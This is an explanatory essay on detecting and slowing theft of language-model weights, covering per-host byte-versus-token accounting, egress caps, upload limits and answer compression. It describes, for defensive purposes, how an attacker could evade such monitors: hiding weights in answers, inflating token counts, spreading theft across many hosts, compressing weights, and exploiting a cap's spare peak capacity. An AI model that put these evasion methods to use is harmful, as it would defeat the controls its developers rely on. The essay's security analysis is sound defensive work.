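# Comparing outbound bytes with generated tokens on AI inference servers to detect theft of model weights

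## Inference hosts, tokens and outbound bytes

Companies that sell access to large language models usually keep the models on servers they own or rent and send customers only the generated text. The model itself is a set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, without the owner's restrictions. In security, egress is data leaving a machine or network, and exfiltration is the unauthorized removal of data. One way to detect weight exfiltration is to compare the bytes leaving each server with the amount of text it has generated. Text takes up few bytes, so if a server sends far more than its text accounts for, it may be sending something else too.

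*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organization RAND, explains why a thief would want the weights in particular. They are the product of the most expensive parts of development. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and pays only to run the model, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the units of text, often a few characters long, that a model reads and writes). A model's architecture, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to remember and take elsewhere. RAND also counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

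### The path of one answer

When a customer types a question into a program built on a language model, the program sends the question, or prompt, over the internet to the provider. A public-facing machine accepts the prompt and forwards it across the internal network to an inference host, the server that holds the weights and generates the answer. The inference host sends the answer to the gateway, a separate machine that passes answers to customers. In many designs the gateway also takes in the prompts. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design of this kind, in which an "API server" is the only point of contact between the inference host and the outside world.

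On the host, software splits the prompt into tokens, about four for every three words by RAND's rule of thumb. An ordinary processor then sends the tokens to accelerators, chips such as GPUs that do the model's matrix arithmetic. The weights are exposed at this stage because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains, the arithmetic needs their actual values, and methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet fast enough for models of this size. The host therefore has to decrypt the weights before it can answer a prompt. Some hardware can isolate the decrypted copy from other software on the same machine, including the operating system.

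Generation has two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text so far and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. The host turns the chosen tokens into text, adds message formatting, encrypts the message and sends it to the gateway, often in small pieces while the model is still generating the rest. The gateway passes it on to the customer.

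A large model does not fit on a single accelerator, so it runs on several, joined by fast links that carry a great deal of data. This traffic is not egress as long as it stays among the machines that together serve one copy of the model. Only bytes that leave the host matter for detecting theft, and in the simple design above they all travel on the link to the gateway.

### Generated, sent and billed tokens

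A response's token count can mean the number of tokens generated, sent or billed, and the three can differ. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a model generates 800 tokens of reasoning that the provider keeps hidden, then a 400-token answer. The customer closes the window when the host has sent 250 tokens of the answer, and the other 150, already generated, are never sent. The host has generated 1,200 tokens and sent 250. If the provider charges for hidden reasoning and for the part of the answer it delivered, it has billed 1,050.

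English text averages about four bytes a token, so roughly 1,000 bytes of text left the host. An estimate based on the billed tokens would have been 4,200 bytes, and one based on the generated tokens 4,800. Either mistake would let an attacker send out more than three times as much data as the answer contained without the total looking odd. Detecting theft therefore means comparing outbound bytes with sent tokens and calculating the surplus, which is the measured outbound bytes minus those that the sent tokens and known overheads should have produced.

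### Terabytes of weights, kilobytes of text

The comparison could work because generated text is much smaller than model weights. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical answer from Anthropic's Claude Opus to a competition mathematics problem is about 1,083 tokens, or 18,000 bits. That is a little over two kilobytes, or about two bytes per token, which is roughly enough to record each token's number in the vocabulary. As text, at four bytes per token, the same answer takes about 4.3 kilobytes.

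The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3 model for anyone to download in July 2026. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) recorded the size of the files as 1.56 terabytes, or 1.56 trillion bytes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters (in effect, individual weights), so each one takes up about four and a half bits. About 360 million answers of the length above would equal the size of those files.

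RAND listed the large size of model weights among its basic assumptions about frontier models, reasoning that size makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. Anthropic already relies on this. Its *Activating ASL3 protections* describes controls that limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights, and presents the weights' size as an advantage for the defender.

The sizes of the leading closed models are harder to estimate because their makers seldom publish parameter counts. In June 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. Newer estimates are higher. Alan D. Thompson, who keeps a table of AI models, reports a method that Bojie Li of Pine AI published in April 2026. Li tested how many facts a model could recall and estimated its size by comparing its score with those of 89 open models. For OpenAI's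 GPT-5.5 this gave about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. At four to eight bits per parameter, the central estimate means 5 to 10 terabytes, but the interval extends from under 2 terabytes to almost 29. A commenter on the essay *My picture of the present in AI* reasoned from the memory of the machines that the models probably run on, and guessed 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and 6 to 7 trillion for an OpenAI model known as Spud. One to ten terabytes seems a fair working range for a frontier model in 2026. The figure of one terabyte, common in the literature on weight theft, is now at the low end of that range.

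Size does not protect small sets of weights, though. Many organizations take a public model and train a small add-on for it, called a LoRA adapter, on private data, so the adapter is the only secret. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues put a typical adapter at 10 to 200 megabytes. They also estimated, from colleagues' use of AI tools, that a team of about 20 people receives about 0.7 gigabytes of output a day. At that rate, an adapter could be sent out in about 20 minutes to 7 hours, depending on its size.

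### How much text a provider sends in a day

A single answer is negligible in size compared with a set of model weights, but a large provider's answers add up over a day. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues estimate that OpenAI produces about one terabyte of text per day, the same size they give for a frontier model's weights.

Their derivation contains an arithmetic error. It starts from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models and that handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. At two bytes per token, they put this at roughly 500 gigabytes, but it is 2 terabytes. They then assume that half the tokens are output and that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter, which gives 4 terabytes after the correction, not 1. But half is probably too high a share for output. A commenter on the essay, using OpenRouter's numbers, suggests a tenth, and their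 own colleagues reported about 20 times as much input as output when using these tools. With a tenth, the corrected figure is 0.8 terabytes, which is close to the original estimate, though more or less by luck.

The companies' own figures allow a separate check. OpenAI (2025) announced at its October DevDay event that its API, through which other companies' software calls its models, was handling 6 billion tokens a minute. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) gave about 22 billion a minute for Google's model APIs, and *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) put the rate at nearly 32 billion by late October 2026. None of these figures separates output from input. The table uses an assumed output share of a tenth and shows the result at both two and four bytes per token.

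| API traffic | Tokens per day, input and output | Output tokens, if one in ten | Text at 2 bytes per token | Text at 4 bytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | 8.6 trillion | 0.86 trillion | 1.7 TB | 3.5 TB |
| Google, second quarter of 2026 | 32 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 6.3 TB | 13 TB |
| Google, October 2026 | 46 trillion | 4.6 trillion | 9.2 TB | 18 TB |

These estimates are rough because the output share could easily be off by a factor of two, and the rates exclude the companies' own chat applications, ChatGPT and the Gemini app, which would raise the totals. The order of magnitude is probably still right, and it matches the size of a model. The commenter who proposed the one-tenth share got a similar result for a single data center, estimating 1 to 10 terabytes of output per day and 1 to 10 terabytes of weights.

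A company that monitors only its total outbound traffic could lose a whole model in a day and see that day's traffic perhaps double. The increase is much larger on the host that sends the model. If 1,000 hosts evenly share one terabyte of daily text, each sends about a gigabyte a day. Sending a one-terabyte model through one of them would multiply that host's traffic for the day by about a thousand.

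### What the attacker can do

The attacker considered here controls the software on one or more inference hosts. Such an attacker can read the weights, make the hosts send any bytes, and make them report any number of tokens, but cannot carry servers or disks out of the building. The attacker might be someone who broke in remotely, an insider, or the infrastructure provider if the model runs on rented machines. Cohere's *Security Model* points out that such a provider can ordinarily read anything in a host's memory.

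Rinberg and colleagues make nearly the same assumptions and state a few more. Their attacker has an outside partner who can pose as a customer, choose the prompts and collect the answers, so stolen data can leave in the answers even if the host can communicate only with the gateway. They exclude side channels, such as signals hidden in the timing of messages or in power consumption, and they assume a log of all the host's traffic that the attacker cannot rewrite. Theft by other routes, such as from a backup or through a developer's laptop, is outside the problem, and no measurement on an inference host would reveal it.

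RAND grades defenses on five security levels. Defenses should stop amateurs at SL1, professional opportunists at SL2, cybercrime syndicates and insiders at SL3, the standard operations of leading state-level attackers at SL4, and those attackers' top-priority operations at SL5. Rinberg and colleagues mainly aim to raise defenses from SL3 to SL4.

An attacker at that level would disguise the theft or spread it across many machines. A compromised host can overstate its token count to make extra bytes look legitimate, or hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers (steganography). Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights, which is 100 megabytes per server for a one-terabyte model. If those servers together also send a terabyte of genuine text per day, each already sends 100 megabytes a day, so stealing the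 entire model would no more than double each server's traffic for one day.

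## The case for comparing bytes with tokens on each host

To use the comparison as an alarm, an operator calculates every few minutes how many more bytes each inference host has sent than its generated tokens account for. Text is so much smaller than model weights that even a rough estimate of legitimate traffic should be enough to detect a fast theft.

### The surplus formula

For one host over one period, the surplus is

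R = B − (bT + cM + K)

R is the surplus in bytes, and B is the number of bytes that left the host. T is the number of tokens sent and b is the average number of bytes of text per token, so bT is the size of the text. M is the number of messages that carried the text, and c is the average size of a message's envelope, meaning everything in the message except the text, such as formatting, encryption and packet headers. K is an allowance for traffic unrelated to answers, such as health checks, logs and an engineer's remote login.

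If the constants are right and nobody is stealing anything, R stays near zero. It is rarely exactly zero, because b and c are averages and individual answers vary around them. The operator therefore also needs to know how much R varies on a normal day.

K needs particular attention because it is the only term that does not depend on how much work the host has done. A thief can send up to K bytes if genuine background traffic is low. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives some reason to think K can be small, because its author expects traffic other than model output, such as remote logins, to be tiny in aggregate. However, the essay is about traffic leaving a whole data center, and its author disclaims any expertise in security. A host that sends detailed logs to another machine would need a larger K.

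Much of the data already exists, because network equipment routinely counts bytes and serving software routinely counts tokens. Red Hat's *Chapter 5. Viewing AI Inference Server metrics* shows how to query vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, for statistics that include the number of tokens per engine step. That statistic counts tokens handled rather than tokens sent, and a compromised host could falsify it, so it is better to count tokens at the gateway.

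Token counts and outbound traffic data tend to go to different people. In *AI Inference Server Observability in Kubernetes*, a post for a security vendor, Hirschberg (2026) classes tokens per second as a performance measure and outbound traffic as a security signal that performance tools miss. Hirschberg recommends watching both but does not suggest subtracting one from the other.

### One accounting period

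Before monitoring starts, the operator calibrates the system by running ordinary traffic through hosts known to be clean, recording B, T and M over many periods, and finding the best-fitting values of b, c and K. The leftover errors show how large R gets when nothing is wrong. The operator uses them to set a tolerance, the surplus above which the system raises an alarm.

Suppose the periods last five minutes. A monitor outside the host reads the counter of bytes sent on the host's link at 12:00 and again at 12:05. The difference is B. Over the same five minutes, the gateway counts the tokens (T) and messages (M) that arrive from that host. The accounting system multiplies, adds K and subtracts the total from B.

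The byte and token counts need to cover the same traffic in each period. If the gateway counts an answer's tokens only when the answer is complete, a long answer that runs from 12:04 to 12:06, across the boundary between two periods, puts some of its bytes in the first period and all its tokens in the second. The first period then appears to have too many bytes for its tokens, and the second too few. Counting tokens as they arrive mostly removes the problem. Keeping a running total does too, because the two errors cancel.

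The system then compares R with the tolerance. A provider with 1,000 hosts makes 288,000 of these comparisons a day. If legitimate traffic exceeds the tolerance once in 10,000 periods, the security team gets about 29 false alarms a day and would soon stop reading them.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, address the same difficulty for a check that reruns prompts on a trusted machine. An alarm that tests every response separately will sooner or later go off on legitimate traffic. Their monitor instead accumulates evidence across responses and limits the probability that it ever raises a false alarm, however long it runs. A byte monitor could use a simple version of this idea, with a high tolerance for any single period and a proportionally tighter one for the host's total over a day or a week. The second tolerance can be tighter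 because random errors partly cancel over time, while stolen bytes add up. Errors in b or c also add up, so the second alarm depends on accurate calibration.

When R exceeds a tolerance, the alarm should include the host, the period and the size of the surplus. The response is a policy choice, but the sequence Rinberg and colleagues suggest for suspicious model output would work equally well here. The operator first reduces the rate at which the suspected machine or user can receive output, then isolates machines that keep producing alarms and examines their code changes, settings and access logs. If several systems raise related alarms, the operator refers them to the incident response team, which looks for what the affected machines have in common.

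### A host that sends 50 gigabytes too much

Suppose a host sends 10,000 tokens a second, all day, at four bytes each. That is 864 million tokens, or 3.46 GB of text. If each message carries 100 tokens and has a 200-byte envelope, the envelopes add 1.73 GB. Suppose also that K is 0.1 GB a day, and that an attacker sends an extra 50 GB at a steady rate over the day.

| | One day | Five minutes |
|---|---|---|
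| Text (bT) | 3.5 GB | 12 MB |
| Envelopes (cM) | 1.7 GB | 6 MB |
| Other traffic (K) | 0.1 GB | 0.3 MB |
| Expected bytes | 5.3 GB | 18 MB |
| Measured bytes (B) | 55.3 GB | 192 MB |
| Surplus (R) | 50 GB | 174 MB |

The host sends more than ten times the expected number of bytes. An error in b could not plausibly explain the surplus, because the text would have to average about 62 bytes per token. The envelope is less certain, because a host that sent its tokens one at a time would need 100 times as many messages. But M counts those messages, so the expected total would rise too. To hide the surplus by inflating the token count, the attacker would have to report another 12.5 billion tokens, more than 14 times the host's real output.

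If the theft runs at a steady rate, the surplus is as obvious after five minutes as after a day. In five minutes, 174 MB has left the host, which is less than a five-thousandth of a one-terabyte model.

A thief could also move the data much faster. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second can move the whole 50 GB in 40 seconds, and 375 GB in five minutes. Three such hosts could send out a one-terabyte model before the first period ended, so the alarm would come after the theft was complete. Shorter periods help, as does a system that cuts the connection automatically. But the comparison only detects bytes that have already left, so something else must keep the link slow enough for the alarm to come in time.

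On a slow link, the thief has to keep sending data for days and pass a new check every few minutes. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model in which a theft that takes n days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that the defender notices it on any given day. A thief who sends 50 GB a day needs 20 days for a terabyte. With even a 20 percent daily chance of detection, the theft succeeds about 1 time in 100. Slowing down to 5 GB a day might reduce the daily chance to 2 percent, but the theft then takes 200 days and succeeds about 2 times in 100.

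These percentages are invented, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that in their detection model p, the daily chance of detection, does not rise when the thief sends more data. They also show that a thief can improve the odds by compressing the weights. They compressed a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, to 1.15 bits per parameter and then repaired it with further training. It lost only 1.6 percentage points on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. If a frontier model stored at 4.5 bits per parameter could be compressed to the same level, a terabyte of weights would shrink to about 256 GB. At 5 GB a day and a 2 percent daily chance of detection, the theft would then take 51 days and have about a 36 percent chance of success. A small daily chance of detection therefore gives little protection against a thief who compresses the weights first.

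### Why the allowance should follow the load

Ordinary network monitoring compares current traffic with past traffic. Cisco's *Introduction to Traffic Profiles* describes a system that observes a network for a learning period and then applies rules to what it has learned. One such rule triggers when traffic spikes to three standard deviations above its mean.

Such a rule works poorly on an inference host because demand varies so much. Suppose that a host sends an average of 10 MB every five minutes, with a standard deviation of 6 MB. The rule triggers at 28 MB. At four in the morning, when few customers are awake and legitimate traffic is only 1 MB, a thief can add almost 27 MB every five minutes without triggering it, or nearly 2 GB in six hours. The rule also raises false alarms, such as when a popular product launch triples legitimate traffic.

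Brown and colleagues argue that inference servers should be easier to monitor than most machines because each does one job and produces output in a consistent format. But they warn that a server's resource use varies a great deal, and that an attack could hide in the normal variation. Comparing bytes with tokens removes the variation caused by demand. At four in the morning, the server generates few tokens, so few bytes are expected and an extra 27 MB is a large surplus. On launch day, tokens and bytes both triple, so R hardly changes.

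When a host is idle, with no tokens and no messages, the formula reduces to R = B − K, and the host is allowed to send almost nothing. In the example above, K allows about a third of a megabyte in five minutes. A fixed limit high enough for the same host at full load would have to allow at least 18 MB in that time, even when no customer was using it.

Rinberg and colleagues propose a rule that would make an idle host send even less. Under their "One-in-One-out policy", a message may leave the inference server only if it matches a request that came in. A compromised host then has to wait for a request before it can send anything, so the attacker needs an accomplice among the customers or has to tamper with answers meant for other people. Rinberg and colleagues recommend combining the rule with traffic monitoring and with identity checks on customers, which make accomplices easier to trace.

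The one-in-one-out rule and the formula are complementary. The rule limits how many answers a host can send, but a single request could still return a 50 GB answer. The formula would catch that answer because its size is out of proportion to its token count. The rule also gives the operator an independent check on M. If the host streams an answer in pieces, the gateway would have to match each piece to an open request and refuse any that arrive after the answer has ended.

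### Finding the host, and finding faults

Checking each host separately also shows the operator which machine to investigate. In a fleet of 1,000 hosts like the one in the example, a theft of 50 GB raises the day's total traffic by less than 1 percent, but the alarm identifies a specific machine, which the operator can disconnect while the other 999 keep running.

Hosts that run the same model and software can also serve as controls for one another. If R rises on only one host, the operator should investigate that host. If R rises on all of them within an hour of a software update, the update probably changed the message format. But an attacker who had tampered with the update would produce the same pattern, so the operator should explain the rise before recalibrating c.

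Most alarms will probably turn out to be faults. An engineer may leave detailed logging on, a bug may make a host send the same data repeatedly, or a backup job may run on the wrong machine. These faults all produce a surplus and are worth fixing. If R stays well below zero, the host appears to have delivered more text than its link carried, which is impossible. Either the token count is too high, b and c are too high, or some traffic is taking a route that the byte counter does not cover. An unmonitored route is a serious finding, whatever its cause.

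Rinberg and colleagues make a similar argument for their method, which reruns a sample of requests and compares the text. They point out that it also detects inference bugs, using nearly identical infrastructure. The argument is weaker for byte counts, because a host that returns wrong answers of normal length sends no surplus bytes. Detecting bugs still matters for adoption, because theft of weights is rare and a company is more likely to maintain a monitor that finds something useful every month than one that finds nothing for years.

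### What standards bodies and researchers recommend

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force, contains the most direct endorsement of comparing bytes with tokens. It sets out what a developer would need to reach SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. The draft adopts security controls from a catalog by NIST, the US standards institute, and adds guidance for AI to each one.

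The relevant control is SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration". NIST lists traffic profile analysis as one technique for it, and describes this as detecting "deviations from the volume and types of traffic expected". In their added guidance, Thiergart and colleagues recommend "bandwidth accounting and monitoring", traffic profile analysis, and monitoring for steganography, all as supplements to a physical limit on bandwidth.

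This guidance supports the general idea more than the particular method. It does not define bandwidth accounting or mention comparing bandwidth with tokens. It also concerns traffic leaving a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network that holds the weights and may contain many hosts, so an organization could follow it without measuring each host's traffic.

Another NIST control comes closer to measuring each host. Myctrl.tools' *SI-4(11) Analyze Communications Traffic Anomalies* reproduces the control, which calls for analyzing outbound traffic at the system's external interfaces and at selected interior points, such as subnetworks and subsystems. Large file transfers are the first anomaly it lists. The link between an inference host and the gateway is a natural choice for an interior point.

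Among researchers, Rinberg and colleagues give the clearest reason to expect the method to work. They argue that defenders benefit from the size of the weights and also because what a model does and sends out, matrix multiplication and text, is largely predictable. However, their experiments test whether a trusted machine can predict the tokens in an answer, not whether the bytes on a network link can be predicted from a token count. That depends on message formats and network software, which the experiments did not involve.

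Nobody appears to have published a trial of the byte-token comparison on production servers. The closest recent work, by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, tests response streams from four open models for altered tokens, not extra bytes. The case for the comparison therefore rests on arithmetic and on long experience with cruder kinds of traffic monitoring. The arithmetic is convincing for thefts the size of the one in the example, because the surplus is many times larger than any likely error. Without measurements of how much R varies on real machines, the arithmetic can't show whether the comparison would detect a theft that adds 5 or 10 percent to a host's traffic.

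A provider could easily collect those measurements. A few weeks of B, T and M from working hosts would show the normal spread of R. The second part of SC-7(10) already calls for exfiltration tests at regular intervals. A provider could use these to test the alarm by sending progressively smaller files of random bytes from a working host until one fails to trigger it.

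## The case for relying on a fixed outbound limit

A fixed outbound limit, or cap, slows a theft enough for an alarm to come in time to stop it. Some researchers treat the cap as the main defense and monitoring as a supplement, because a cap slows a theft even if nobody notices it.

### What a cap guarantees

If a link can carry at most C bytes a day, a file of S bytes takes at least S/C days to send. The host in the earlier example sends 5.3 GB on a normal day. Suppose its operator limits the link to twice that, or about one megabit per second. A thief could then send at most 37 MB in five minutes, compared with 375 GB over an unrestricted 10-gigabit link. Sending a one-terabyte model would take at least 94 days.

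This calculation does not use token counts, so a compromised host cannot raise its limit by reporting a false count, and the operator has no averages to calibrate or tolerance to choose. The limit also applies to thefts that the comparison would miss. If an attacker hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, bytes and tokens still match, but the answers count toward the limit. An author's comment under *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* adds that a limit is easy to check, because it should take fewer than 200 lines of code or may just be the capacity of a wire.

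Detectors can fail for a long time without anyone knowing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the company's latest risk assessment, describes a setting that exempted outside contractors who rate the models' answers from the filters that block dangerous biology questions. For the eleven months this lasted, the setting also turned off the log of what the filters would have flagged. The filters were unrelated to weight theft, but a byte monitor could fail in the same way. A cap can also fail, for instance if an engineer raises it for a large transfer and forgets to lower it, but anyone can test it by trying to send data faster than it allows.

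However, caps on individual hosts add up. If 1,000 hosts can each send 10.6 GB a day, an attacker who controls all of them can send a one-terabyte model in a little over two hours. Only a cap on the total traffic leaving the whole group of machines helps against that attacker, and the main proposals use this kind of cap.

### Greenblatt's upload limit

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed such a limit in 2024, based on the total data a model's servers would send over its working life. If all the answers a model ever gives take up less space than its weights, the operator can set the lifetime limit below the size of the weights. An attacker who controlled every machine inside the network would still not get a complete copy.

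Greenblatt estimated about a 25 percent chance that this approach could work fairly cheaply and that thieves would then have to defeat the building's physical security. He gave about a 60 percent chance that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defense even without a strong guarantee.

The argument for the strong version was partly economic. A company that expects to generate far more text than it trained on would usually do better to spend more on training. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, a guide to how large a model to train, a developer uses about 20 training tokens per parameter. Greenblatt therefore expected the lifetime output of a company's best model to be no more than a few orders of magnitude larger than the model. He imagined a 100-terabyte GPT-6 that wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, or 800 trillion tokens in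 total. Compressed to an optimistic tenth of a bit per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the model.

These numbers look less favorable now. Frontier models in 2026 are probably 1 to 10 terabytes, so 10 terabytes of answers would equal or exceed the weights. A book for everyone is also no longer an extreme amount of text. At its October 2026 rate, Google's API would produce 800 trillion tokens in about six months if a tenth of its traffic is output. Google spreads that traffic over several models, which helps somewhat, but the strong version now seems infeasible for a popular commercial model, though still plausible for a model that a company keeps for its own research.

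Greenblatt also described how to build the limit. The data center would have thick concrete walls, shielding against radio signals and a single entrance that every cable passes through. Splitters on the optical fibers would feed several independent monitors, some with specially manufactured hardware in case ordinary components contain backdoors. The cables that carry data out would be physically unable to send the weights quickly, which would slow a theft even if every monitor failed.

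Even a perfect limit leaves some attacks open. An intruder can run the model where it is and take only its answers, which Greenblatt considered much less bad than losing the weights but still a serious problem. The limit also gives little protection to small secrets such as adapters.

### The SL5 draft and Anthropic's controls

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires the cap and treats bandwidth accounting only as a supplement. Hardware must limit how fast data leaves each Weight Enclave, the isolated network that holds the weights, and the limit must prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected". The draft gives no figure for the cap, which each organization would set based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

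The draft concerns a company that uses its models mainly for internal research, on a network with no outside connections. A fixed outbound limit is much easier to apply there than on a public API. Programs that need large amounts of data can run inside the enclave, next to the weights. Before an answer leaves, the enclave can remove the model's hidden reasoning or combine many results into one. It could also send only a high-level plan for an experiment and leave a weaker model outside to carry it out. The draft assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that must leave, and requires other controls where they are not.

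The cap also means that anything too large for the link must travel on encrypted disks, which might make it impractical to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question. They thank security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing, but say this does not imply endorsement.

Anthropic caps outbound bandwidth on machines that serve the public. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls and calls them more unusual and experimental than the company's other new measures, many of which follow established practice. Installing the controls made Anthropic work out how data was leaving its internal systems, which also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. The company expects to lower the limits until it is very difficult to steal the weights before being detected, even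 for an attacker who has compromised much else. It regards the cap as a step toward moving the weights to networks with no outside connection, which it may eventually have to do.

The company gave no figure for the limit in 2025, and its later publications reveal little about progress. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists egress controls first among ten notable measures, but their stated aim is only to make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. The August report still lists them but, as ai.rud.is points out, redacts caveats on six of the ten measures without identifying which six, so an outsider can't tell whether the cap has known gaps. Both reports exclude the most capable state attackers from the threats the company's defenses are meant to stop.

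### How compressing answers lowers the cap

A provider with public customers can't set the cap below the traffic its customers need, but it can reduce that traffic. Greenblatt's design uses two data centers, an inner one that holds the valuable model and an outer one that serves customers. Both hold a copy of a weaker model that the company can accept losing.

When a prompt arrives, the outer data center gives it an ID number and passes it inward. The strong model writes the answer. The inner data center compresses the answer using the weak model's predictions and sends the result out with the ID. The outer data center then uses its own copy of the weak model to recover the text. The prompt, hidden reasoning and rejected drafts never have to be sent out.

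The compression method, arithmetic coding, uses fewer bits for tokens to which the weak model assigned a higher probability. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with a 50 percent chance takes one bit, one with a 99 percent chance takes about 0.014 bits, and one with a one-in-a-thousand chance takes about 10. Without any predictions, encoding one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits.

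Greenblatt thought 0.1 bits per token was plausible. Fabien Roger ran a first test for the essay with Pythia, a family of small open models, in which he trained a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model's predictions were good enough to compress the larger model's answers to less than one bit per token, but 0.1 seemed unlikely without further measures. The test was also fairly easy, because the larger model always chose its most probable token.

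Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested three ways to compress answers. The first is lossless, so the customer receives exactly the text that the model wrote. They sorted a large collection of real chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M, into 50 topics and trained adapters for Mistral-7B, a small open model, on ten of those topics. Without an adapter, Mistral compressed unseen conversations to 0.18 of their original size. With the adapter for the right topic, the ratio fell to 0.09, or about 1.5 bits per token. The ratio for Gzip, an ordinary compression program, was 0.77.

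In practice, the system has to choose an adapter before it sees the answer. A program that chose from the prompt alone picked the right topic 55 percent of the time, but still reached a ratio of 0.10, because even an adapter for the wrong topic improves compression. Results on a second collection, WildChat, were similar. All these ratios take the original size to be about two bytes per token. Plain text takes four bytes per token, so ratios measured against it would be about half as large.

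The second method shortens the text before compressing it. Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote answers to 90 competition mathematics problems (AIME) and 257 short programming tasks (MBPP), then rewrote them as briefly as possible. On the mathematics problems, compressing the original answers gave a ratio of 0.073, and compressing the rewritten ones gave 0.039. Choosing the best of ten rewrites lowered this to 0.034. The rewritten answers were about four times shorter, but the ratio only roughly halved because dense text is harder to predict. Choosing the most compressible answers changed accuracy by only a few percentage points. However, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues did not measure whether those answers were as clear or complete, which matters to a customer who wants an explanation.

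In the third method, a weaker model, Claude Haiku, drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it. Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its draft. The inner data center can run its own copy of Haiku to generate the same questions, so it only has to send out the ten answers, at one bit each. On eight sets of mathematics, science and programming problems, this gave ratios of 0.0006 to 0.0037. Among problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not, Haiku's revised answer was correct 23 to 72 percent of the time on the easier sets and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones.

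Those recovery rates overstate how much ten bits can convey. In a control experiment, Haiku answered its own questions and did nearly as well on most of the sets. The 72 percent comes from only 12 problems, and Haiku reached 67 percent on them by itself. On AIME, it did better alone, with 11 percent against 7. Opus also had access to the correct solution when it answered, which it would not have with a real customer. And all eight sets contain problems whose answers a researcher can mark right or wrong, unlike requests for advice or a short story.

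*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* converts these ratios into time, rounding down. It assumes a one-terabyte model, one terabyte of customer text per day (measured before compression), and a thief who uses the entire outbound link.

| How the provider sends answers | Ratio | Days to send the model |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 | 1 |
| Compressed with a small model | 0.18 | 5 |
| Compressed with a small model and topic adapters | 0.09 | 10 |
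| Rewritten briefly, then compressed | 0.034 to 0.039 | 20 |
| Ten yes-or-no answers, if they always worked | 0.0006 to 0.0037 | 250 |

The 250-day figure is hypothetical, because a real system would need a fallback for answers that Haiku could not recover. If one answer in ten needed lossless compression at a ratio of 0.09, the average ratio would be about 0.013 and the time would fall to about 80 days.

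Even the lossless method requires both copies of the weak model to produce the same probabilities. Different chips and workloads cause tiny numerical differences, and one mismatch can garble everything after it. Restarting the code at regular intervals limits the damage to one block, but Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues still consider the problem open.

The other problem is that compressing the text doesn't shrink the envelope around each message. The host in the earlier example sends 3.5 GB of text and 1.7 GB of envelopes a day. Compression to 1.5 bits per token would cut the text to about 0.16 GB, but the total would fall only from 5.3 GB to 2 GB. Greenblatt anticipated this and suggested a purpose-built network protocol that would put about ten tokens from each of 128 answers into a single message.

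Thieves can compress weights too. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could shrink them by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss, which would cut the 20 days in the table to between 30 and 5 hours. Compression saves the attacker less time if the provider already stores its weights in a compact form. In the earlier example, the weights shrank only about fourfold, which would cut the 20 days to five.

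### The room a cap leaves for peaks

The table also assumes that the cap exactly equals legitimate traffic. In practice the cap has to be higher, because demand varies and a cap that is too tight delays customers' answers. A commenter on the essay pointed out that an attacker can use this spare capacity without drawing attention. Taking over the whole link would make every customer's request fail for days, which someone would surely notice.

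Suppose compression has reduced a provider's traffic to 100 GB a day, and the busiest hour runs at three times the average rate. A simple cap must then allow 300 GB a day. On an average day, 200 GB of that is unused, so a thief can send a one-terabyte model in five days without delaying any answers. On a holiday with half the usual traffic, the thief can use 250 GB.

The essay's author replied that the extra room probably would not change the order of magnitude, and suggested a more flexible cap called a token bucket (unrelated to language-model tokens). The link builds up a sending allowance at a steady rate r, up to a maximum D, and each byte sent uses up some of it. Unused allowance can cover a busy hour, but the link can send no more than D + rt over any period t. If the provider sets r at 120 GB a day and D at 50 GB, the link can still handle short peaks, but the thief gets only about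 20 GB on an average day. The theft then takes about seven weeks, or less than two weeks if the thief first compresses the weights to 256 GB.

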